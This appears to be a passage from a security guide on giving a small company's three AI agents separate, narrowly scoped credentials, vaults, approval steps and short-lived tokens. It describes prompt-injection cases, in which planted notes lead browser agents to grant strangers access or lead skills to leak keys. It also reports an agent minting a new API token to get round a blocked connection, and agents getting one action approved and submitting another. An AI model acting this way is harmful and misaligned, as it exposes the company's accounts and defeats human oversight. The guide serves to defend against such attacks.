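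South expects most companies to begin with an enhanced service account, whose token also includes the agent's model, provider and version. This could be useful to Pellworth, since some models misuse stray credentials far more often than others. A service could, for example, refuse access to an agent after its owner switches it to an untested model.

An experimental proposal would also extend SCIM, a standard that companies use to create and remove staff accounts in many services at once. Each agent would have an entry with owners and group memberships. When the company retires the agent, one deletion would remove its access from every connected service.

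These systems help only where the service recognizes them. South describes limited interoperability between vendors, who are each developing their own approach, and a small trade journal is unlikely to support any of these approaches. A gateway can partly solve this by accepting the agent's token and presenting an ordinary API key to an older service. Three agents are few enough to keep track of individually, so Pellworth would probably get more from separate vaults and a registry than from a new directory product.

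### The arrangements compared

The table applies each arrangement to Pellworth. The rows for separate accounts and delegated access assume that each agent also has its own vault.

| Arrangement | What one compromised agent exposes | Whose name the records show | How to cut off one agent | Upkeep | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared vault | All 12 credentials | The shared account, in the vault and often at the service | Replace the vault key on every machine and all 12 credentials | One vault | Lowest |
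| A person's login | Everything the person can reach | The person | Change the person's password and end their sessions | Little, until the person leaves | No extra seat |
| A vault account per agent | 4 or 5 credentials | The agent in the vault, often the company at the service | Close one vault account, replace 4 or 5 credentials | Three vaults and one overlap | An afternoon |
| An account per agent at each service | The agent's own 4 accounts | The agent | Close its accounts | 12 accounts | Extra seats at some services |
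| Delegated access | What people have approved for the agent | The agent and the person, if the service records both | Withdraw the approvals | Renew approvals when staff change | Low where services support it |

Giving each agent its own vault account brings the largest improvement for the money. It provides most of the reduction in exposure and doesn't depend on anyone outside the company. Separate accounts at a service and delegation mainly make it easier to attribute actions and to stop one agent, so they are worth paying for where a wrong action would be expensive or hard to trace.

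### The mailbox problem

Separate vaults change little about the shared mailbox, because both agents still log in to the same account. If an invoice disappears or a customer gets a strange reply, the mail service's records don't show which agent was responsible. The vault's records identify the agent only if just one of the two had fetched the password.

Password-reset links can also expose accounts whose credentials aren't in the research agent's vault. If the accounting software and the payment processor send reset links to the office address, someone who controls the agent could get into both accounts, unless the services require a second proof of identity that isn't in the mailbox. Without that requirement, the agent's four credentials would give access to six accounts.

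Pellworth can fix this part by giving the research agent its own address and moving its newsletters and price lists there. The company would then have 13 credentials and 13 pairs, with no overlap. Re-subscribing takes a few weeks, so both agents keep the old password until the last newsletter has moved.

The new address doesn't protect the bookkeeping agent from instructions planted in its own email. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that permission at one boundary doesn't carry over to the next. An agent may be allowed to read a document but not to send it to anyone. Vault accounts can't enforce that distinction because they control which credentials an agent gets, not what prompts it to use them.

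Records that correctly identify which agent took an action can still be misleading. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a hypothetical company whose procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's rights and approves payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions.

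The same guidance recommends separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. Pellworth could split the bookkeeping agent in two. One agent would read the email and pass on only a supplier name, an invoice number and an amount. The other would have the payment credentials but no access to the email. None of the three fields could carry an instruction planted in an email to the second agent, although a convincing fake invoice would still get through.

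### What the official guidance recommends

The government bodies agree that each agent should have its own identity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell developers to build every agent as a distinct principal (a party that other systems can recognize and grant permissions to) with its own keys or certificates. They warn that attackers can steal keys that organizations leave unchanged for long periods, share between agents or protect badly.

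The guidance also advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, Pellworth's bookkeeping agent shouldn't have access to a bank or a payment processor, however carefully the company separates its accounts. Many businesses will grant such access anyway, which goes beyond what the six agencies recommend.

The NCSC, one of the six, published further advice on August 20, 2026. Turner reports that it wants each agent to have a unique identity, distinct from human users and individual systems, and only the permissions its task requires. The NCSC counts API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys and signed-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the potential damage if the agent fails or an attacker takes it over. This supports counting what each agent can reach, as in Pellworth's 36 pairs. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls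 for Agentic AI Systems* adds that formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

NIST goes further and wants the agent's identity tied to the user or system that operates it, which favors delegated access. In its post, NIST calls credential sharing "a bad idea in all contexts". It acknowledges that consumer services are a harder case, because the company has little control over the agent's identity and may be unable to tell an agent from its user. NIST concludes that people will keep sharing credentials unless the secure method becomes the easy one.

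NIST doesn't yet offer instructions that Pellworth could follow. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) set out ideas for a possible project. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a conference talk in November. NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE) now plans a project to demonstrate ways to identify and authorize agents. The center's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is its term for AI), summarizes the responses and still invites comments.

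The agencies base their case for separate identities on decades of trouble with shared passwords and long-lived keys. They don't cite measurements of how much separate identities reduce harm from agents. Their argument is still convincing on exposure, where the arithmetic is simple, but the benefit for attribution depends on whether anybody reads the records.

### A rule for choosing

Pellworth should choose separately for each service, since one answer for the whole company will be too strict for the trade journal or too loose for the bank.

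1. Give every agent its own service account in the vault, with access only to the credentials it needs. There is rarely a good reason to skip this step.
2. At each service, use delegated access if the agent works for a particular person and the service records both names.
3. If the agent works unattended, or the service can't record both names, give the agent its own account or at least its own key, and name a person who is responsible for it.
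4. If the service offers accounts only to people, read its terms. If they permit automated use, open an account that only the agent uses, with a named person responsible. If they forbid it, a person should do that step and hand the agent the result.
5. Share a login only if it meets the conditions below.

| Service | What the agent should use there |
|---|---|
| Mail | The office address for bookkeeping, a new address for research |
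| Accounting software | A token that names the bookkeeping agent and the office manager |
| Bank | A separate user for the agent if the bank agrees, otherwise the manager downloads the statements |
| Payment processor, search service | A key for that agent alone |
| Code host, package registry, cloud | The coding agent's own account or key |
| Web shop's server | The deployment account |
| Price database | A separate seat if the provider permits automated use, otherwise an employee exports the prices |
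| Trade journal | The company's existing login, if the terms allow it |

Sharing a login is defensible when the service permits it, everyone who can read the credential needs it, and the worst misuse would be easy to put right. That rules out any login that can move money, delete records or receive password-reset links for other accounts. A named person should also be able to replace the password quickly, and the company should not need to know exactly who did what. The trade-journal login meets these conditions, since the likely worst outcome is that a stranger reads articles about tiles on Pellworth's subscription. NIST would object even to this, but a second subscription would add very little safety.

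A shared vault has to meet the same conditions for every credential in it, which is realistic mainly for copies of a single agent. If Pellworth ran ten copies of the research agent on the same work, each would need the same credentials, so separate vaults would not remove any unnecessary access. Pellworth would still need an identifier for each copy to tell their actions apart. The office mailbox does not meet the conditions because it receives reset links, so Pellworth should set a date for removing the research agent's access to it.

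## Limiting which secrets an agent can read, create or change

A separate vault account for each agent determines which credentials the agent can open, but not what it may do with them. The research agent needs to read the trade-journal password but has no reason to change it. If it had permission to change the password, one page of bad instructions might lead it to lock the whole company out of the journal. Products differ in how finely they can separate permission to read from permission to write, and some dangerous changes happen outside the vault.

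### What a 1Password service account can do

1Password's *service-account* command reference lists three permissions that a service account can have in a vault: reading, writing and sharing items. By default, an account can only read. Writing and sharing both require read permission, so an agent that can store secrets in a vault can also read everything else in it.

The permissions cover a whole vault, so if the bookkeeping agent can read the accounting token, it can also read the bank password in the same vault. The only way to hide one entry from the agent is to keep it in a different vault.

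The account cannot create vaults unless someone separately grants it that right. None of Pellworth's agents needs the right, and an agent that had it could put new credentials in a vault that nobody thinks to review.

1Password doesn't allow any change to a service account's vaults or permissions after creation. This prevents a common mistake, in which a colleague adds the bank vault to the research agent's account "for now" and forgets about it. It also makes access harder to remove, because Pellworth has to create a new account and put its token on the agent's machine to take away even one permission. Rotating the old token doesn't help, because the replacement has the same permissions. An administrator can turn off service-account access to a vault, but only for every service account at once. Doing this for the vault with the shared mailbox password would cut off the bookkeeping agent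 along with the research agent.

Nobody can give a service account access to an employee's built-in Personal, Private or Employee vault, or to the default Shared vault. If Pellworth keeps its office passwords in the default Shared vault, somebody has to move the ones that agents need into another vault. The restriction applies only to the vaults themselves, so an employee can still copy a personal login into a vault that an agent can read.

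According to 1Password, a service account can't create another service account or manage users, and people can give it access only to vaults they can access themselves. An attacker who hijacks the research agent therefore can't use the password manager to set up a second account as a way back in.

On the Teams plan, 1Password also limits each token to 1,000 reads and 100 writes an hour. That might slow down a thief at a large company, but Pellworth has only 12 credentials, so an agent with write access to all of them could overwrite every one within the first hour.

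### Which limits encryption enforces

1Password says the twelve permissions a person can have in a vault vary in strength. Encryption enforces only one, the right to view items. Someone without the vault's keys can't decrypt it, even with a full copy of the encrypted data.

1Password's server enforces the permissions for editing, creating, archiving, deleting and importing items, and for managing the vault. An agent with read access has the vault's keys, but the server rejects its changes if it lacks write access. 1Password acknowledges that it, or somebody with access to its server, could in principle bypass these limits. For Pellworth, that risk is remote compared with the risk of a hijacked agent.

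Only the 1Password apps enforce the remaining five permissions, which include copying passwords, exporting and sharing. The app can hide a password from a colleague, but the decrypted data is still on that colleague's device, and 1Password advises against relying on these limits to stop hostile behavior. The limits would do even less against an agent that can run programs on the device. Withholding the share permission from a service account is similarly weak, because an agent that can read a password can also paste it into an email.

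Reading is also the one permission that Pellworth can't fully take back. When an administrator removes it, the server stops supplying the vault's contents, but the account has already received the keys and possibly the secrets. A password that the agent fetched last week may be in its conversation history or in a script it wrote. The trade journal will keep accepting that password because its login page isn't connected to Pellworth's vault. Only changing the password at the journal makes the old copies useless, so Pellworth should plan to replace credentials whenever it narrows an agent's read access.

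### Writing without reading

HashiCorp Vault, a secrets manager, can separate the two rights. It arranges secrets by path, like files in folders, and an administrator writes policies that list what an account may do at each path. HashiCorp's *Policies*, the product's own documentation, confirms that reading, creating and updating are separate capabilities and that Vault denies anything a policy doesn't grant. Its examples include policies that grant only "create" or only "update". For new secrets from the research agent, Pellworth could write:

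```
path "secret/data/intake/research/*" {
  capabilities = ["create"]
}
```

With this policy, the agent can deposit a new secret but can't read it back. It also shouldn't be able to replace an existing secret, because changing an existing key requires the "update" capability, according to KodeKloud's training notes, *Vault Policies Capabilities*. HashiCorp warns that few parts of Vault distinguish creating from updating, so the policy needs a test with a dummy secret. The first write should succeed, but reading the secret or writing to it again should fail.

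Write-only access protects a password after the agent has stored it. If the agent stores a password on Monday and an attacker hijacks the agent on Thursday, the attacker can't fetch the password from the vault. But if the model made up the password itself, a copy is already in its context. Write-only access therefore works best when an ordinary tool generates the secret and stores it without showing it to the model. It suits only an agent that sets up access for something else, such as a coding agent that creates a database password for a web shop, because an agent that will use the credential itself needs a way to obtain it.

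Three details of these policies are easy to get wrong:

- A "read" can create something. The capabilities follow the type of web request instead of its effect, and HashiCorp gives the example of generating a new database login, which counts as a read. An agent with an apparently read-only policy might be able to make itself database accounts all day.
- Permission to list a folder reveals the name of every secret in it, including those the agent can't open. An entry called "bank-password-old-still-works" gives away too much.
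- A path that ends in "research*" also matches "research-bank". The slash before the asterisk in the example prevents this.

### When an agent creates access

Vault permissions control what goes into the vault, but not what an agent does at a service once it has signed in. If the coding agent's cloud key includes the right to make more keys, the agent can make one, put it in a script and never store it in the vault.

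NordLayer, the security vendor behind the story of the leaked passwords, has described a case of this kind. Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, reports that a new API token got round a blocked connection. This is another anecdote from the company, but it is easy to believe, because a block usually applies to one route or one credential, and a new token can open another route. Read and write permissions in a vault wouldn't have prevented it. The solution is to limit the credential the agent already has, which shouldn't allow it to create tokens, invite users or change security settings.

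An agent can also create access for someone else. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) reports tests in which browser agents read a page with a planted note, then approved a stranger's request for access to the user's account or registered an outside address to receive the account's data. Without a defense, this happened in every run. Telling the model that only the user's task could authorize such a grant helped only partly. A check at the service that compared each request with what the task had named stopped all of these grants. The stranger's access outlasts the agent's session, and Pellworth's vault has no record of the new credential because it belongs to the stranger.

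Routine account creation also causes problems. Over a few months, the research agent might register with a dozen price-comparison sites under the office address. Each account has a password but no owner, and may include a trial that turns into a paid subscription. Closing the agent's vault account later would leave all the site accounts open.

Changing a password is riskier than creating one because the change has to succeed both at the service and in the vault. If the bookkeeping agent changes the mailbox password and crashes before saving it, the office loses access to its email and any reset links sent there. The agent could also overwrite a correct vault entry with a wrong value, which nobody would notice until the next login failed. Restoring an earlier version of the entry can fix the second mistake but not the first, because the mail service no longer accepts the old password.

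### A procedure for new credentials

Pellworth should ban the bookkeeping agent from creating credentials. Banning the other two agents would push a lot of small jobs back onto people, so it would be better to give each of them a separate intake vault and have a person check everything that arrives there. The vaults should be separate because an agent that can write to a 1Password vault can also read and overwrite what is already in it.

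1. Before creating anything, the agent names the service, the purpose and the access it wants. A named owner agrees or refuses. The owner is an employee, never another agent.

2. The agent or its tool creates the credential with the narrowest scope the service offers and an expiry date, say 30 days away. The date has to be set at the service, because a date typed into a vault entry doesn't stop a key from working. The account's recovery address should belong to the owner, so that the agent can't later reset the password by itself.

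3. The tool saves the credential in the agent's intake vault at once, as a new entry, with the owner and expiry date in the notes. If it replaces an older credential, the old one stays active until somebody has tested the new one.

4. Within two working days, the owner signs in to the service and checks the actual scope. If the credential is acceptable, the owner moves the entry to the agent's main vault, where the agent can read it but not change it, and adds it to the company's inventory.

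5. If nobody has claimed an entry after a week, somebody revokes the credential at the service and then deletes the entry. Deleting only the entry would leave a working key with no record of it.

6. Once a month, the owner compares the service's own list of keys and connected apps with the inventory. This is the only step that would catch a key the agent never deposited.

HashiCorp Vault can enforce part of step 3 with a policy that rejects new secrets lacking required fields, such as an owner. This doesn't work with version 2 of Vault's key-value store. In 1Password, the owner has to check the notes manually.

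The periods are judgment calls. The priority is to keep the intake vault nearly empty most of the time, so that a hijacked agent finds little there to read or overwrite and an unexpected entry is easy to spot.

### Approval according to risk

The first step of the procedure requires a person's approval, but asking for it every time an agent opens the vault would be too burdensome. Hartman (2026), in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, proposes asking only when the risk justifies it. The draft describes a credential broker, which holds the real credentials and, once a request is approved, either makes the call itself or gives the agent temporary access. An individual wrote the draft for the internet standards body, and it expired on September 30, 2026, so it is useful as a design but isn't binding.

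| Tier | Requests it covers | What happens | Example at Pellworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, automatic | Low-risk, authorized in advance, in line with the agent's usual behavior | The broker approves at once | Research agent reads the trade-journal password |
| 2, human | Moderate risk or unusual for this agent | A person gets a notification, and the broker refuses after five minutes without an answer | Research agent registers with a new price site |
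| 3, human with strong authentication | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves with a passkey or security key | Somebody replaces the payment-processor key |

Hartman wants requests to go to the agent's owner instead of a general queue, because the owner knows what the agent is supposed to be doing. At Pellworth, the developer would handle requests involving the coding agent, and the office manager would handle those involving the other two.

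Strong authentication in the third tier proves that the right person approved a request, so an attacker who has got into the manager's messages can't approve one in her name. It doesn't make her more likely to notice a bad request.

The draft's second tier also has a weakness, because the approver's notification includes the agent's stated reason for the request. The broker must ignore that reason when it applies its own rules, since a hijacked agent can write a persuasive one. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) gives better advice, which is to build the notification from the actual request, list every recipient in the title, and keep the agent's own words in a collapsed box if they appear at all. The system should then execute the exact request the person saw. In four of the agent systems tested for that paper, an agent could get approval for one action and submit another.

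Pellworth can get much of this without a broker. Permission to read a vault lets an agent retrieve its credentials at any time, for routine logins or unusual ones, without anyone's approval. But the company can keep its most dangerous credentials out of the agents' vaults, so that a person has to do the jobs that need them. Doing a job by hand is slower than pressing "approve" and harder to do without thinking.

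### Whether people read what they approve

People who see many approval requests stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were probably safe.

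Stronger evidence comes from a test in which 1,053 paid participants each got a permission prompt for a dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) stopped it. According to an account on the website Hyrax, the rate was roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for making that reviewer the default, so it had a reason to publish such a result, and the test covered commands rather than credentials. Still, the low rate early in a session suggests that sending fewer prompts would not be enough to solve the problem.

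Other evidence supports this. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments per review fell by 22%. The agents may have improved in the meantime, which would justify some of the rise. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges. These survey answers are self-reported and probably overstate how careful people are.

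Tired users also find ways to stop the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files, and in 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval. The "don't ask again" option in Claude Code also saves passwords to a settings file. According to Cybernews, Apiiro found real secrets in such files in 1,105 public repositories, and in 539 of those Claude had coauthored the commit that changed the file.

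Hartman suggests limiting how often an agent can ask, flagging changes in its pattern of requests, forcing a pause after a run of approvals, and sending occasional test requests to check that the approver is paying attention. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and auditing long streaks of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds enforced breaks and monitoring of whether reviewers still ask questions when the stakes rise. These ideas are sensible but mostly untested on approvals of agents' actions, and Pellworth can't rotate reviewers because it has only one office manager. *Approve What, Exactly?* recommends capping pending requests and locking out an agent after repeated denials, but accepts that this only reduces an attacker's chances. Hartman also concedes that technical controls can't fully solve the human part of the problem.

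Two experiments tested changes to the approval process. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
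| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Rearranging those facts, the last step, may also have helped, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Nobody made more than 12 decisions after practice, so the study can't show whether the benefit lasts through months of routine requests.

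In the other experiment, people who set standing rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who approved every action individually. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who approved each action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Another group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw fewer prompts but blocked only about 40%. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. The few "never" rules blocked the action every time they applied.

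Reviewers in both experiments did much better than participants in Anthropic's test, probably because judging requests was their only task for a few minutes and bad requests were common. An office manager who gets one bad request among hundreds while doing other work is more like Anthropic's participants.

Pellworth should therefore decide in advance what an agent can never do, enforce that through vault permissions and scopes, and treat human approval as a second safeguard. The few requests that still need approval should show the approver what the new credential will open, for how long, and what the agent was originally asked to do. Asking for approval of a whole plan instead of each step may also help. According to Hyrax, Anthropic's users reject 39% of plans, though people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

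### Permissions for Pellworth's three agents

Each agent can read but not change the contents of its main vault. The mailbox password has its own vault until the research agent moves to its new address.

| Agent | Read only | Read and write | New credentials | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Bookkeeping, Mailbox | None | Never, the office manager creates them | Office manager |
| Coding | Coding | Coding-Intake | Test keys that expire, after approval | Developer |
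| Research | Research, Mailbox for four weeks | Research-Intake | Free sign-ups, after approval | Office manager |

No agent can share items or create vaults. The bookkeeping agent has the strictest limits because its credentials can move money. The coding agent gets an intake vault because developers need new test keys all the time, but the developer still creates any key for the live shop.

An administrator can create the research agent's account with one command:

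```
op service-account create research-agent \
  --vault Research:read_items \
  --vault Mailbox:read_items \
  --vault Research-Intake:read_items,write_items \
  --expires-in=4w
```

Because nobody can edit the account's access, the administrator has to create a new account when this one expires after four weeks, this time without the Mailbox line. If the agent's newsletters haven't moved by then, its mailbox access continues only if somebody decides to extend it. The mailbox password needs replacing on the same day, because the agent has had four weeks to read it.

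A person should run the command on their own computer, because it displays the account's token once, and if the agent ran it, the token would end up in the agent's context. Before the agent starts work, the administrator should test that the token allows reading the trade-journal password but not reading the bank password or changing the trade-journal entry.

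## Giving keys and tokens to an agent's programs

The command that creates the research agent's vault account displays a token, which somebody has to put where the agent's programs can use it. Pellworth must do the same with every other API key and access token. Vault permissions limit which secrets an agent can get, while the delivery method determines how many copies end up on the agent's machine and how long a stolen copy works.

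The table lists the usual methods for APIs and command-line tools, from weakest to strongest.

| Method | Who holds the secret | For how long | What a hijacked agent can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted into the prompt | The model context, the conversation history and the model's provider | Until someone replaces it | Repeat it to anyone |
| Environment variable | The agent's process and the programs it starts | While they run, though a copy works until someone replaces the secret | Print it, use it or send it away |
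| Fetched from a vault at run time | The vault, and briefly the tool that fetched it | Seconds in the tool, though a copy works until someone replaces the secret | Fetch everything its vault account can open |
| Short-lived token | The agent's tool holds the token, another system holds whatever produced it | Minutes or hours | Use the token until it expires, then ask for another |
| Proxy that adds the credential | The proxy | Permanently, but outside the agent's reach | Send any request the proxy allows |

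This ranking covers only how well each method protects the secret. A proxy that forwards every request can allow more damage than an environment variable containing a read-only key.

### Secrets in prompts and environment variables

People paste keys into the chat because it takes no setup. A hijacked agent can read a pasted key without using a tool, and can leak it just by writing it somewhere the attacker can see. Pellworth should treat any pasted key as leaked and replace it.

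Storing a key in an environment variable keeps it out of the chat and the code, but by default every program inherits a copy of the variables from the program that started it. The best evidence of what agents' programs do with these copies is Chen and colleagues' study of skills, a type of agent add-on.

In February 2026 the researchers took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace that listed 170,226 skills, and randomly sampled 17,022 of them. Keyword searches and code analysis narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in a closed container stocked with fake credentials, which carried a marker unique to that skill. Each skill did its advertised task three times. In three more runs, the material it processed contained a planted instruction, such as a web page telling the agent to output the API key. These tests flagged 1,427 skills, which three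 researchers reviewed by hand to separate leaks from legitimate use.

Confirmed leaks appeared in 520 skills (3.1% of the sample), with 1,708 separate issues. Attackers had built 83 of these skills to do harm. One offered weather forecasts while it read the user's credential file and sent the contents to an outside address. Careless developers wrote the other 437, which accounted for 1,371 of the issues.

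| Careless practice | Issues | Share | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposing secrets in output, mostly lines left over from debugging | 1,007 | 73.5% | 352 |
| Writing a secret into code, documentation or configuration | 249 | 18.2% | 107 |
| Passing secrets insecurely, for example in command-line arguments | 110 | 8.0% | 77 |
| Leaving secrets in command history or temporary files | 5 | 0.4% | 5 |

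Debug output caused 73.5% of the careless issues and about 59% of all 1,708 issues. Printing a credential does little harm on a developer's own screen, but an agent's debug output enters the model's context. One skill for Google Workspace printed both the access token and the refresh token, so anyone who could question the model or plant an instruction for it to read could ask for them.

The 3.1% figure may be too low because the detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript and could not follow a secret copied from one variable to another, and because malicious code can stay inactive during a test. The figure also counts skills rather than installations, and all the skills came from one marketplace. The researchers call 89.6% of the affected skills (466 of 520) exploitable, meaning that they exposed credentials when they ran, not that thieves had used those credentials. They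 also found signs of AI assistance in 72% of the cases with secrets written into the code, but that figure can't show that AI tools made the problem worse without knowing how common such signs are in skills generally.

Even if few skills leak credentials, the risk grows with the number an agent has. If someone installed ten skills at random, the chance that at least one leaked credentials would be about 27%. People don't choose skills at random, but few read the code. Any of the ten could read every variable in the agent's environment, including keys for services that the skill doesn't use.

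Pellworth can reduce this exposure by setting a variable only for the one program that needs it, instead of in the terminal's startup file. The secret shouldn't go on the command line, where other programs on the machine may be able to read it. Before using a new skill, the developer can test it as the researchers did, by running it with a fake key and searching the conversation history for that key. Chen and colleagues also want frameworks to remove recognizable credentials from output before the model receives it. This would catch a secret printed in an ordinary debug line, but not one that a program has encoded first.

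### Fetching from a vault, and the first secret

A tool can instead open the vault for each call, read the key, use it and discard it. The research agent's search tool would hold the search key for perhaps a second. Other programs would no longer inherit a copy, and a replacement key would reach the agent without anyone editing a file. However, an agent that can run commands can fetch the key the same way and print it.

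The program also needs a credential to open the vault. Pellworth has removed four secrets from the research agent's machine and added one token that gives access to all four. Encrypting the token doesn't solve this, because the program needs a key to decrypt it, and that key must be stored somewhere too. Engineers call this the first secret, or "secret zero", problem.

A person could type a password each time the agent starts, but then the agent couldn't restart unattended at night. Another option is workload identity federation, in which the platform that runs the program issues a signed statement identifying the program, and the vault accepts that statement instead of a stored token.

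### Federation with GitHub Actions

1Password Credential Broker uses federation to supply secrets to GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated jobs on GitHub's machines. Suppose Pellworth keeps its code on GitHub and wants such a job to publish its software packages. According to 1Password's administrator instructions and developer guide, the setup and a run of the job would go as follows.

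1. An administrator creates an integration in 1Password and enters the name of Pellworth's GitHub organization. 1Password displays an integration key, which the administrator saves as a secret in GitHub's settings.
2. The developer puts the package-registry token into a 1Password Environment (a named set of variables) and connects it to the web shop's repository. The developer can restrict access further, to one workflow or one branch.
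3. When the job starts, GitHub gives it a signed token that states the repository, branch and workflow.
4. The job presents this token to 1Password, which checks the signature and compares the details with the policy.
5. If they match, 1Password releases the secrets in that Environment. The job needs the integration key to decrypt them.
6. The job publishes the package and ends, and GitHub's token expires.

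The 1Password Credential Broker does not use a stored vault token. It still uses an integration key, but that key can only decrypt. Writing for the company in *1Password Credential Broker is now in public preview*, Malnick (2026) explains that someone who stole the key would also need a valid token from GitHub for an approved job. A stolen service-account token, by contrast, opens the vault by itself.

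Three weaknesses remain, the first being that the secret a job fetches may outlive the job. Malnick (2026) concedes in *Introducing 1Password Credential Broker* that a database password may still be long-lived in the database, and that the first release did not rotate credentials automatically. If a build script copies Pellworth's registry token, the copy will work long after the job has ended.

The job can also expose the secret to more programs than necessary. 1Password's sample workflow turns on an option that saves the fetched secrets as environment variables, so programs in later steps of the job, including a compromised build tool, can read them. The guide's other option makes each secret an output of the step that fetches it, and the developer can pass that output to only the step that needs it.

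The third weakness is the workflow file. If the coding agent can change that file on the approved branch, it can add a line that sends the token elsewhere, and GitHub will still correctly confirm the repository and branch. Pellworth should therefore require the developer's approval for every change to that branch.

The product entered public preview in July 2026. It requires a 1Password Business account and doesn't work for private repositories on GitHub's free plan for organizations. Malnick described controls for AI agents as a work in progress. For now, the product suits fixed jobs like this one better than an agent that decides which secret it needs next.

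Some services accept the platform's signed token directly, which is better because no long-lived key exists for the job to fetch. GitHub's *OIDC in Google Cloud Platform* shows a job exchanging its token for a Google Cloud access token, and OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for GitHub Actions* describes a similar exchange for OpenAI's API. These methods all require a platform that can confirm the program's identity. The developer's laptop has no such platform, so Pellworth can use federation for jobs that move to GitHub Actions but not for the coding agent.

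### Database logins that expire

HashiCorp Vault can create a new credential for each task instead of handing out a stored one. *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, by Lynch and Panchal, describes the vendor's design for this. If the developer asked an agent about yesterday's orders, for example, Vault would create a credential for that task.

1. The developer signs in to the agent's web page through the company's identity provider, the system that manages staff logins. The provider issues a token that lists the developer's groups.
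2. The agent exchanges this token for a new one that identifies both the developer and the agent.
3. The agent passes the new token to a separate database tool, which presents it to Vault.
4. Vault checks who issued the token, which tool should receive it and which agent requested it. The developer's groups then determine which policy applies.
5. Vault creates a username and password in the database, with only the rights in that policy.
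6. The tool runs the query and returns the orders to the agent. The login later expires.

In a proof of concept, HashiCorp gave each chat session its own database login. The model never needed the password, and the login expired after five minutes, so a copied password would soon stop working. The program proved its identity to Vault with a token from Kubernetes, a system for running programs on groups of servers, so this version also didn't need a stored secret to log in to Vault. HashiCorp says the application isn't ready for production.

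The second step is an OAuth token exchange, which Ganesan describes as a standard way to swap one token for another that names both parties. The new token can also have a narrower scope than the original.

In Lynch and Panchal's example, the sample request is for permission to read products, but the sample token returned also permits listing, writing and deleting them. The token lasts about 85 minutes, compared with five minutes for the login in the proof of concept. Pellworth should check the permissions and expiry time in the token it receives rather than assume they match the request.

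The sample request also includes a stored password for the agent application. The application therefore still needs a first secret for the identity provider, though no longer for Vault. Federation could remove that secret too, if the provider accepts it.

With expiring logins, the agent can't reach the database when Vault is down, and each login adds database connections. Lynch and Panchal mention a less demanding alternative, in which Vault rotates one login that several sessions share, but those sessions are then indistinguishable to the database.

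### Tokens that work only with a key

An ordinary short-lived token is still a bearer token, so a thief can use it from another machine until it expires. DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", prevents this by tying the token to a key. Hartman includes it in the design for a credential broker:

1. The agent's software makes a pair of keys and sends the public one to the broker.
2. The broker issues a token tied to that public key.
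3. The software signs each request with the private key and sends the signature along with the token.
4. The service checks both, and rejects the token if the signature is missing or wrong.

If the service supports DPoP, a token that turns up in a log or a chat transcript is useless without its private key. But if the key is in a file beside the token, a malicious install script can take both. A hijacked agent on the original machine doesn't need to steal either, because its own software will sign the request.

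Ganesan's proposed Agent Authenticator would keep the private key in secure hardware, where programs can use it but not copy it. A separate background program would hold a different key for each agent at each service. It would sign only within limits a person had approved with a passkey. The limits would specify the services, the permitted actions, those that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. After checking the signature and the limits, the service would issue a short-lived token tied to the agent's key.

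The design also uses the passkey's protection against fake websites. The software that runs the agent would take the site's address from the actual connection, and the model couldn't supply a different one. If a planted instruction sent the agent to a fake bank, the authenticator would have no key for that address. An agent could pass work to another agent only if the second agent had the same limits or tighter ones.

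Nobody has built the Agent Authenticator in full, so there are no measurements of its speed, cost or ease of use. Ganesan compares the design on paper with five real incidents and expects that it would have blocked or contained all of them. On most desktop systems, hardware can't confirm which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator would rely on ordinary software for that check, and an attacker with administrator rights could defeat it. Services would also have to accept the authenticator's signatures. Pellworth can't buy the authenticator today, but the principle that trusted software should fix the destination also applies to simpler tools.

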